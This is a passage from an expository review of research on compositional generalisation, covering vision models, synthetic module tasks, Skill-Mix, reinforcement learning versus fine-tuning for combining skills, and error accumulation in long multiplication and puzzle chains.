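A pretrained model might already have learned additive vectors during pretraining. Uselis and colleagues tested several such models, including CLIP and DINOv2, a large vision model that learns from images without captions or labels. They first applied the theorem directly, using two combinations per value to estimate a vector for each colour, shape and so on, and then classifying unseen combinations with those vectors. In every dataset the best model exceeded 90% on at least one property, though no model was perfect. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on shape,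 size and orientation.

They also trained small classifiers on the models' vectors, using varying shares of the combinations. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations of the irregular shapes.

| Pretrained model | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| DINOv2 | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

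All the pretrained models beat a network trained from scratch. But even CLIP, which handles changes of picture style well, needed wide coverage in the new task. Some of these errors may come from the small classifiers, which were trained on the same incomplete grid and could have learned its accidental associations. CLIP's own training data may also have contributed. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in the 400 million captioned images of LAION-400M and found that most pairs never occur, including plausible ones.

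### Composing small networks

Redhardt and colleagues used no images. In their experiments, each task is to imitate a small neural network that the researchers assembled from a stock of M modules. A module is a matrix of weights, Θ. To make a task, they choose up to K modules, give each a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and add them:

f(x) = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + … + z_KΘ_Kx).

Here x is a list of input numbers, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final matrix that all tasks share. Redhardt and colleagues call this family of tasks a hyperteacher. The learner is a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of fully connected layers, that receives x and a description of the task and must produce f(x).

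The network adds the modules' contributions before applying the ReLU, so the learner can't get the answer to a combined task by adding the answers to simpler ones. Suppose module A contributes 3 to a hidden unit and module B contributes −2. After the ReLU, A alone gives 3, B alone gives 0, and together they give 1. But the modules interact by the same rule in every task, unlike in the exceptional case of the red star, so there is something general to learn.

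There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32, even before the strengths vary. Redhardt and colleagues trained the learner on some tasks and tested it on others. It did better on the held-out tasks as the number of training tasks grew, and the number it needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better if they had enough training tasks, even though they have more room to memorise. Transformers made better use of additional tasks than the plain networks did. The main findings held in a second family of tasks, which involved choosing actions in a simple grid world with several combined goals.

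These results depended on which tasks were in training. Every module had to appear in some task, and the modules had to be connected, so that no group of them appeared only with one another. Redhardt and colleagues prove that without connection, different hyperteachers can produce identical training data but differ on the remaining tasks, as the two versions of the green star do. Performance fell when they broke either condition. It also dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

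They also compare the cost of recombining with the cost of memorising. They prove that a network with on the order of

1/√ε + M

neurons can imitate every task in a hyperteacher to within an error of ε. For a given accuracy, then, each extra module costs a fixed number of neurons. Going from 16 modules to 32 roughly doubles that part of the cost, while a network that stored each selection of three separately would need room for almost nine times as many. As modules are added, recombination becomes by far the cheaper solution. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that it does so because training tends to favour simple solutions, and they leave the conditions for this as an open question.

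### Reading the components from hidden activations

If the learner recombines modules, its internal activity might show which modules it is using. Redhardt and colleagues tested this with a linear readout, which predicts each module's strength from a weighted sum of the activations in a hidden layer. On held-out tasks, the readout scored between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

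In the most striking case, the learner received only examples of a task's inputs and outputs, not a description. A linear readout from those examples scored −0.23, but a readout from the hidden layer scored 0.90, so the network had extracted the components and encoded them in a simpler form. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the list of strengths directly, networks that failed on new tasks lost this information in their deeper layers. Across networks with different sizes and training sets, readout quality closely tracked performance on new tasks.

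A good readout doesn't prove that a network uses the components in this form, and it isn't enough for recombination. Uselis and colleagues could read both properties perfectly from networks that still failed on many unseen combinations. However, they trained their readout on every combination, which made their test easier than predicting the components of held-out tasks.

Redhardt and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in four image generators, FLUX.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They prompted the generators for pictures such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt, and another AI model judged whether the pictures matched the prompts. The generators succeeded more often on types of prompt whose components were easier to read from the generators' activations. Differences in readability accounted for 49–76% of the variation in success, depending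 on the generator.

### COGITAO and its eleven sequences

COGITAO is a program that generates puzzles on a grid of coloured squares. The learner receives a few objects and a code for a sequence of transformations, such as "move up, then rotate", and must produce the resulting grid. The program has 28 transformations and can combine them into millions of sequences.

In the main test of recombination, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained networks on three transformations, alone and in pairs, but left out one pair. The best network, a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, solved 81.0% of new puzzles with familiar sequences of transformations and 0.1% of those with the missing pair. The other three designs solved none with the missing pair. Scoring was strict, since a puzzle counted as solved only if every square was right, but the networks also got most of the squares belonging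 to objects wrong.

Increasing the training set from 100,000 puzzles to a million left accuracy on the missing pair at zero. In that run, 73.3% of the answers were exactly what one of the training sequences would have produced. Networks with 25 million parameters did no better on new sequences than those with 1 million.

These results seem to contradict Redhardt and colleagues directly, and *COGITAO* cites their paper as the reason for testing model size. But each experiment used only three of the 28 transformations, which make at most 11 different training sequences. A million puzzles only provide more examples of those sequences, which a network can easily learn as 11 separate rules. At this scale, recombination has hardly any of the advantage over memorisation on which Redhardt and colleagues base their explanation.

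Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave the puzzles to large language models, with five worked examples in each prompt. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model in late 2025, solved 39 of 50 puzzles when the examples included the required sequence and 14 of 50 when they did not. The drop is large, but the model still solved more than a quarter of the puzzles without being shown the sequence. That score is hard to compare with the other results because nobody outside Google knows which similar puzzles the model had already seen.

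### How far the results conflict

The disagreement about data is mostly about terminology. Redhardt and colleagues increase the data by adding different tasks, which Uselis and colleagues would call increasing diversity. Adding only more examples of the same combinations had little or no benefit in experiments on recognition, drawing and COGITAO's puzzles.

The apparent conflict over coverage is sharper, but coverage percentages are hard to compare without the size of the grid. Redhardt and colleagues withheld 99% or more of the tasks in some experiments, while Uselis and colleagues found reliable success only above 75% coverage. Yet 1% of 100,000 tasks is 1,000 tasks, and 75% of a ten-by-ten grid is only 75 combinations. The number of different partners for each component is probably a better guide, as the results of Sethi and colleagues suggest, although it can't be the only factor.

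Results also depend on the kind of task. COGITAO's networks had some success with new sequences in one easier experiment, where every transformation was a movement in some direction, and solved 30–51% of the puzzles with a missing pair. Movements add up, so one step up and one step right give the same displacement in either order. Rotating and cropping don't combine this way, and their order can change the result. The hyperteacher also adds its modules together before the ReLU, so the best evidence that scale helps comes from tasks whose parts are combined by addition.

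There is less evidence on model size. Only Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks recombine better, and only with enough different tasks. The networks in COGITAO were of similar size, so small size alone doesn't explain their failure. Sethi and colleagues tested a model about 14 times larger, but only on single skills, where it extrapolated better for number and position but not for size or rotation.

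COGITAO could settle much of this. Its 28 transformations make 784 ordered pairs, so researchers could train networks of several sizes on several hundred pairs and test them on the rest. If the networks still failed, that would be strong evidence against relying on scale for operations whose effects don't add. Success would suggest that the original networks had too few combinations to learn from. Nobody can run the same test on ordinary photographs or text because, as Redhardt and colleagues point out, the components of real data are mostly unknown, so researchers can't count which combinations are missing.

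## Language models that combine skills, and what reinforcement learning adds

One way to test whether a model trained on ordinary text can recombine skills is to request combinations so unusual that many of them must be missing from its training data. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) does this with 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens. All of them appear in Wikipedia, so any large model's training data should include each one. The test picks k skills at random, together with one of 100 fairly rare topics, and the model must write a text about the topic that shows all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences.

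For one prompt, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about duelling that contained a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. In its answer, a duellist says his victory is as certain as the fall of an object, reasons that he must be nimble because most duellists of his reputation are, and claims that only uneven ground could defeat him. The answer covers all four skills but uses four sentences. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to write such a text themselves.

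A text earns full marks if it shows every skill, stays on topic, makes sense and is short enough. Each model wrote three texts per prompt, and the best one counted. When GPT-4 did the grading, it earned full marks on 94% of prompts with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six. GPT-3.5 earned full marks on 8% with four skills, and LLaMA-2-70B, a large open model of the time, on 2% with three. Yu and colleagues also scored a stricter version, which leaves out 17 skills that are common on the web and gives no credit for a skill if the text names it.

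### Counting the combinations

There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 skills from 100, and pairing each choice with one of 100 topics gives 7.5 billion different prompts. Yu and colleagues estimate that a large web corpus contains up to 50 billion sentences, so it could in principle hold an example of every combination. Showing that a model could not have seen them all therefore also requires an estimate of how rare the skills are.

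They estimate that an average skill in the stricter version appears in at most 1.44% of short pieces of text, and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of pieces that combine k given skills with a given topic is at most

0.0144ᵏ × 0.0022 × 50 billion.

The table sets this number beside GPT-4's scores on the stricter version.

| Skills (k) | Expected examples of each combination in the corpus | GPT-4, full marks |
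|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 95% |
| 3 | 330 | 66% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

With four skills, GPT-4 could have seen every combination several times in its training corpus. With five, at most 7% of the combinations can have appeared there, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least two-fifths of its successes must have been on combinations it had not seen. With six, nearly all of its successes must have been on unseen combinations.

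The margin at five skills is small. Yu and colleagues could check the independence assumption only for pairs of skills. If sets of five occur together twice as often as the formula predicts, or if GPT-4 trained on twice as much text, its successes need not include any new combinations. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, a 2024 follow-up by Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, estimates that 11% of five-skill combinations appear in a typical corpus, which leaves almost no margin. The margin at six skills is about eighty-fold, so errors of this size would not eliminate it. But the 8% success rate probably rests on very few texts. Only about a third of random six-skill prompts contain none of the 17 common skills, so if the stricter scores come from the original 100 prompts, as their description suggests, 8% amounts to two or three successes.

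The calculation also doesn't show how a model produces a new combination. Each pair of skills occurs thousands of times on each topic, so GPT-4 could build a text with six skills by joining familiar pairs, much as networks did on SCAN's random split. Those networks had more trouble with "jump", which they had learned only by itself.

### Fine-tuning on two and three skills

Zhao and colleagues came closer to that case. They fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, on 13,957 texts in which GPT-4 had earned full marks for using one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48 skills, from areas such as logic and reasoning about other people's beliefs, appeared only in single-skill texts. The table shows how often Mistral-7B earned full marks for combining these 48 skills.

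| Fine-tuning texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| One skill each | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| One or two skills | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| One, two or three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Practice at combining rhetorical skills therefore helped the model combine logical ones, and practice with up to three skills helped it combine four and five. LLaMA-2-13B improved less, from 1% to 9% with four skills and from 0% to 2% with five. The number of skills per text mattered more than the number of texts. On the full list of skills, LLaMA-2-13B scored 1% with four skills after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills each, and 11% after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which had three.

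GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning texts and also graded the results, so it might have favoured models that had learned its style. When Zhao and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus as the grader instead, the gains remained. But many of the skill pairs had surely appeared in the models' pretraining data, and the models were imitating a stronger model that could combine skills. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to combine skills without a stronger model to imitate.

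### Pass@k, and the claim that reinforcement learning only reweights

Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training doesn't need such a teacher. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Only attempts the model already produces can earn a reward, so RL might just make its better answers more frequent without teaching it anything new.

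Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, where k is now the number of attempts. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is 87%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@k for large k measures whether it can solve it at all.

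Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's pass@1, the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, while lowering its pass@100, the share it solves at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose a benchmark is half type A problems and half type B. Before RL, the model solves type A problems on 30% of attempts and type B problems on 2%. After RL, it solves type A problems on 90% of attempts and never solves type B problems. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from about 93% to 50%.

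In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared RL-trained models with their base models on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed many. The reasoning in the RL-trained models' answers was already present among the base models' samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can add new patterns of reasoning.

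### String functions with meaningless names

On an ordinary benchmark, nobody knows which skills a problem requires or whether pretraining included similar ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both difficulties by defining 25 functions that change a string of letters and giving them meaningless names such as func_16. One function collapses repeated neighbouring letters into one, and another doubles every letter. Collapsing "tiheass" and then doubling gives "ttiihheeaass", but doubling first and then collapsing gives "tiheas". Because the order matters, these functions don't combine by simple addition, unlike the parts in the most successful scaling experiments.

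Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the code of one function at a time and had it work out the function's output for various strings. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. Without the code, the model had to learn what each function's name meant.

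The second stage gave the model only the functions' names. The researchers divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from the first group and tested it on the second. The test functions were like "jump" in that the model had learned what each did alone but had never practised using one inside another. The table compares three versions of the second stage.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
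|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. The reward depended only on the final string, and the model saw no demonstrations of how to combine functions.

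Accuracy falls faster with depth than one might expect from a model that has fully learned to combine functions. If the 64% came from two equally reliable, independent steps, each would succeed 80% of the time, and three such steps would all succeed 51% of the time. Part of the shortfall may arise because some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder.

RL on two-function problems also changed the kinds of errors. On three-function problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified most failures by models without this training as ignoring part of the composition or misreading how the functions were nested. RL on two-function problems eliminated the first kind of error, and most of the remaining mistakes were in applying single functions. The first training stage may have caused some of the original errors, since it used a great many problems with only one function. Llama's pretraining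 data also included plenty of code, which contains nested functions. RL may therefore have restored or strengthened an existing ability to follow nesting instead of creating a new one.

### Why fine-tuning did worse on the same problems

The fine-tuned model in the table trained on the same two-function problems as the RL model. The researchers collected the model's correct solutions, trained it to predict the text of those solutions, and repeated the process with the improved model. It still got only 15% of new two-function problems right.

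RL makes unsuccessful attempts less probable, while this kind of fine-tuning discards them. A model that ignores the collapsing function still gets the right answer when a string has no repeated letters, and fine-tuning then teaches it to copy the faulty solution. RL also rewards that attempt, but it discourages the same mistake on strings with repeated letters. This could explain some of the difference in results, but the RL run also updated the model after much smaller batches, and the experiment doesn't isolate which difference between the methods mattered.

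He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Fine-tuning on solutions written by a program worked well for problems of the trained length, but it did much worse on longer ones, where RL did better.

Neither result rules out that predicting text can teach a model to combine skills. It did so in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 wrote the texts, and in MLC, where each training problem required a new combination. The quality and variety of the examples probably matter as much as the training method.

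### Transfer to a number puzzle

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice with strings would help in a different task, Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. For example, given 95, 14 and 18, the player can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. Every model in the table except the one in the last row had learned the basic skills of Countdown by fine-tuning. None of the models had any RL on Countdown.

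| Training | Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers |
|---|---|
| Basic skills of both tasks | about 17% |
| The same, plus RL on single string functions | about 20% |
| The same, plus RL on one and two string functions | 35% |
| String skills only, plus RL on one and two string functions | 0% |

With four numbers, the third model solved about 6% of puzzles, and the others almost none. The second row suggests that additional RL alone doesn't explain the gain, and the last row shows that practice at combining skills doesn't help without the component skills. It is still surprising that practice at tracing nested functions helps a model search for a sum. The model may have learned something broader than composition, such as carrying a calculation through to the end.

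### Rare answers and absent ones

Yuan and colleagues also compared models by pass@k. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up with the RL model as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' results. On harder problems, the RL model's lead grew. With five functions, it went from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

They take this as evidence of a new skill, and suggest that earlier studies missed such gains because they used problems the base models could already solve. RL on such problems gives a model little incentive to learn anything else, and an average over easy and hard problems can hide an improvement on the hard ones.

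The widening gap rules out the simplest version of the reweighting claim, in which a thousand samples from the base model would contain everything that RL can produce, but it doesn't establish that the base model lacked the skill. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the RL model solves it once in 20. With one attempt each, the gap between their success rates is about 5 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts it is about 90, because the RL model almost always succeeds and the base model still succeeds less than 10% of the time. With 100,000 attempts, both almost always succeed. Enough attempts would close the gap for any problem that the base model has some chance of solving, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

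Part of the dispute is therefore over what to call a "new" skill. For someone using the model, raising the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20 is as good as creating the ability. Practice with one group of functions also helped the model combine another group, which is more informative about where the ability came from. More frequent success on the training problems doesn't by itself explain that improvement.

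### RL on separate skills

RL on single string functions produced almost no ability to combine them, and several other experiments had similar results. Sun, Hu and colleagues tested models on mathematical problems with *OMEGA*, a 2025 benchmark that distinguishes three kinds of generalisation. Exploratory generalisation means solving harder problems of a familiar type, compositional generalisation means combining two skills learned separately, and transformative generalisation means finding a new method when the familiar one no longer works.

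The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with RL on 1,000 problems in each setting. Exploratory gains were sometimes large. In logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% on problems as hard as those in training and reached 83% on harder ones. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points on problems as hard as those in training and by 8 points on harder ones. Accuracy on the hardest problems often didn't improve. On the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, it stayed at 3% even when they added harder examples to the training set.

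For compositional generalisation, the training set might include greatest common divisors of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. The test would then ask for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4),

for which the answer is x² + 1. RL improved the separate skills, in one case from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on the combined problems typically rose by less than 6 points. In further experiments the gains reached 7.5 to 15 points when the two skills were closely related, and shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced one or both skills.

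Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded combination, so it resembles their own RL on single functions. But *OMEGA* also requires a different kind of combination. A model can apply one function to another's output without changing either, whereas finding a common divisor of polynomials requires adapting a method used for whole numbers. Success with strings therefore doesn't imply that practice with combined problems would fix the failures in *OMEGA*.

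He and colleagues directly compared practising single steps with practising whole multi-step tasks. Their tasks involve data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A multi-step task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

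RL on single steps improved accuracy on those steps but gave little or no reliable gain on sequences, whereas RL on sequences improved both. The difference was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. On these tasks, all the models were nearly perfect on single steps, but the one trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero accuracy on the full task. The result held for three small models, and a pilot study with requests for several software tools showed the same pattern.

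This asymmetry arises because a model can't do well on sequences without getting the first step right, but it can do well on single steps and still fail on sequences. Errors accumulate over a sequence, and its later steps start from states that may be rare or absent in single-step training. Part of the advantage of training on sequences may come from extra practice, since He and colleagues kept the number of training updates equal but each sequence contains several operations.

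Practice with combined problems also helps in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems into artificial chains, where the answer to one problem becomes part of the next. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of three-problem chains after RL on pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

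It is less clear how much combination a model must see before RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five algebra problems brought large gains if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise it brought none, even though the model already had the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result from Yuan and colleagues, whose model had practised only single functions before RL. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began RL with pairs, which their model sometimes solved, while a model that starts with chains of three to five may never earn a reward to learn from.

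### New patterns and longer puzzles

Raising the number of functions from two to three both lengthens the chain and arranges familiar parts in a new way, which are different challenges. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates them using Countdown puzzles. It replaces the numbers in a solution with letters, so that 9 ÷ 3 + 1 becomes the pattern A ÷ B + C. Length generalisation then means solving puzzles with more numbers than in training, while compositional generalisation means using a new pattern with no more numbers than in training.

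Ordinary Countdown datasets are a poor test of this because they consist mostly of easy sums. A random generator can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. It also discards most multiplications and divisions because their results are too large or not whole. Park and colleagues instead chose the pattern first and then found numbers to fit it, so all patterns were about equally common.

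Qwen2.5 models were trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers. The table shows pass@32, the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | 4 numbers (trained) | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 7 billion parameters | 98% | 75% | 45% |

These figures overstate reliability because one success in 32 attempts is enough to count. The smallest model soon produced most five-number patterns at least once but took much longer to use them reliably.

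To test whether models could learn new patterns, the researchers removed A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training set. The smallest model still learned to use them, starting with the three-number pattern. The base model could already write such expressions, but it hardly ever did so for the right puzzles, even with 512 times as many attempts. RL seems to have taught it when to use a pattern it could already write, so the result doesn't fully support either side of the dispute.

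Some patterns remained harder than others. One way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model writing this from left to right has to start dividing 8 before it has written the divisor, which must equal one third. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck and consider it a fundamental barrier. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it divided one number by an expression containing the other three, compared with 77% when the longer expression came first.

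In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, the figures were 80% and 83%, and for subtraction the order thought to be harder did slightly better. This suggests that the weakness shrinks as models get larger. But the measure covers only answers in which a model chose a given pattern, so it misses puzzles where the model never tried the right pattern.

### Skills shown only in the prompt

In all these experiments, training had put the separate skills into the model's weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested whether a model could combine skills that it met only as examples in its prompt. One prompt uses an asterisk to mean "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign to mean "swap the words":

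| Kind of example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First skill | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Second skill | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both together | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |

The model must then answer "* Rich Humble #" with "Proud Poor". It has already learned what opposites are, but not that an asterisk means it should give them.

Across 12 open models and nine such tasks, more examples of both skills together raised accuracy, as expected, but more examples of the separate skills usually lowered it. The models often applied only one of the two skills, and became more likely to apply the first as the prompt included more examples of it. They seemed to look for an example with a matching symbol and copy the operation it showed. Before RL on two-function problems, Yuan and colleagues' model made much the same mistake, often ignoring one of the functions.

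Adding worked steps to the combined examples didn't reliably help, because the models could still match a skill to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting each single-skill example as a combined example with one step marked as missing, which showed where that skill belonged. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is more recent than early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Training on such problems might also help, as it did with MLC.

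### When the target needs a new skill

He and colleagues also tested their sequence-trained models on tasks that required skills missing from the RL training. One task was to build a search tree from points with several coordinates, whereas training had used single numbers. Another described clinical appointments in ordinary language, and the model had to recognise that the problem called for a search tree. Accuracy on these tasks improved only modestly, but the gains persisted when they changed the shape of the trees and kept the required skills the same. These results fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice with strings didn't help a model that lacked the basic skills of Countdown.

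The transformative problems in *OMEGA* go further, because the familiar skill hinders the model. In training, a model might list cases to count the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts. In the test, it must count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases grows with n, but there is a shortcut. With unlimited copies of each letter there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat one letter throughout are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

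After RL on the familiar methods, accuracy on transformative problems was often 0%. Accuracy rose by 10 points in one setting, but Sun and colleagues found that the model was still using the familiar method on problems simple enough for that method to work. In another setting, which concerned the rank of a matrix, RL raised accuracy on the familiar problems by 56 points but lowered accuracy on the transformative ones from 70% to 40%.

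## Long chains of steps: multiplication, puzzles and proofs

Language models became less accurate with each additional string function they had to nest, even though they had learned every function separately. Many tasks need hundreds of steps. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied longer chains using multiplication, because researchers can list and check every step.

A calculation can be drawn as a graph. To work out 7 × 49 by hand, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. Then 7 × 4 is 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and the answer is 343. Each number is a point in the graph, with arrows leading to it from the numbers it depends on. Longer factors make the graph deeper, because more steps depend on earlier ones, and wider, because there are more intermediate results to track at once.

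ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 59%. Accuracy fell to almost zero for longer numbers of up to five digits.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, including most of the possible problems up to a certain size, to see whether training would help. The model became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but did very badly on larger ones, much as the SCAN networks failed on commands longer than those in theirs. Fine-tuning on worked solutions, an early form of chain of thought, had the same result. Training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, which cost $50,000 for one run, didn't help either.

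Chain of thought can therefore be brittle outside its training distribution. GPT-3 was trained on examples with every step written out, but it didn't learn a procedure that it could repeat more times than in those examples. However, GPT-3 is an old model, and it learned to imitate one fixed way of laying out the work. Newer models with RL post-training can develop their own ways of working and checking, so they may generalise better.

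### Matching familiar pieces

To explain how the models could get so many answers right without having learned the procedure, Dziri and colleagues counted how often each intermediate result, together with all the steps leading to it, occurred in training. These pieces of calculation were much more common in training for problems the models solved than for those they got wrong. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar pieces of calculations instead of applying general rules. But steps without large carries may be both more common and easier, which could also explain the correlation.

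The written solutions are better evidence. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size absent from the training data, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. The model can't have derived those answers simply by following the steps it wrote. Some digits also need very little calculation. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the factors, so a number ending in 3 times a number ending in 4 always ends in 2.

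*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found similar partial knowledge in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model that had to answer without writing out its working. It got 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but across all the problems its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Small Llama and Gemma models didn't show this pattern, so it may depend on how a particular model represents numbers.

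### Multiplication with and without working

More recent models multiply far better if they can reason at length before answering. The table gives results for 2025 models, taken from *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), which counts an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits are right.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
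|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for the smallest problem that GPT-5.2 gets wrong when it has to give only the answer. GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied all 15,876 pairs of numbers up to 126, but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Only one digit is wrong, which looks more like a slip in a calculation than a failure to recall an answer.

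Sato also tested a family of older Qwen models. The correlation between accuracy on a problem and how common the problem was in a large collection of web text was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. Sato interprets this as a shift from memorising to calculating. That may be right, but the largest model was 98.6% accurate, so it made too few errors to show a strong correlation.

Tools remove most of the difficulty. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and reply with just the answer. Every model lost accuracy as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short Python script, and its remaining errors came from not using the script or from copying the result incorrectly.

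### How errors accumulate

If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability that all n steps are correct = pⁿ.

At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives the number of steps that a model can complete with even odds:

n = ln(½) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at even odds |
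|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Reducing a model's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete tasks ten times as long. On a benchmark of single steps, the same improvement appears as a gain of less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

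The Tower of Hanoi is a standard example of a long task. The player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. To have an even chance of getting all of them right, a model must get each move right with probability 0.5^(1/1023), or about 99.93%.

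Some real errors fit the formula well. Models write a sum from left to right, so they must anticipate carries from columns they haven't reached. Bie and colleagues found that many errors occurred next to columns adding up to 9 or 10, where carries are hardest to anticipate. The models seemed to get each of these columns wrong independently, with a fixed probability. Two random 100-digit numbers have about 19 such columns, so an error rate of 2% on each would leave about 68% of the sums correct.

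Errors in a long chain of steps are not always independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on, and that models make more mistakes when the preceding text contains their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

The formula also leaves out recovery. Suppose a chain that is on track goes wrong at the next step with probability ε, and a chain that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability c. If s is the chance of being on track now, the chance after one more step is

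(1 − ε)s + c(1 − s),

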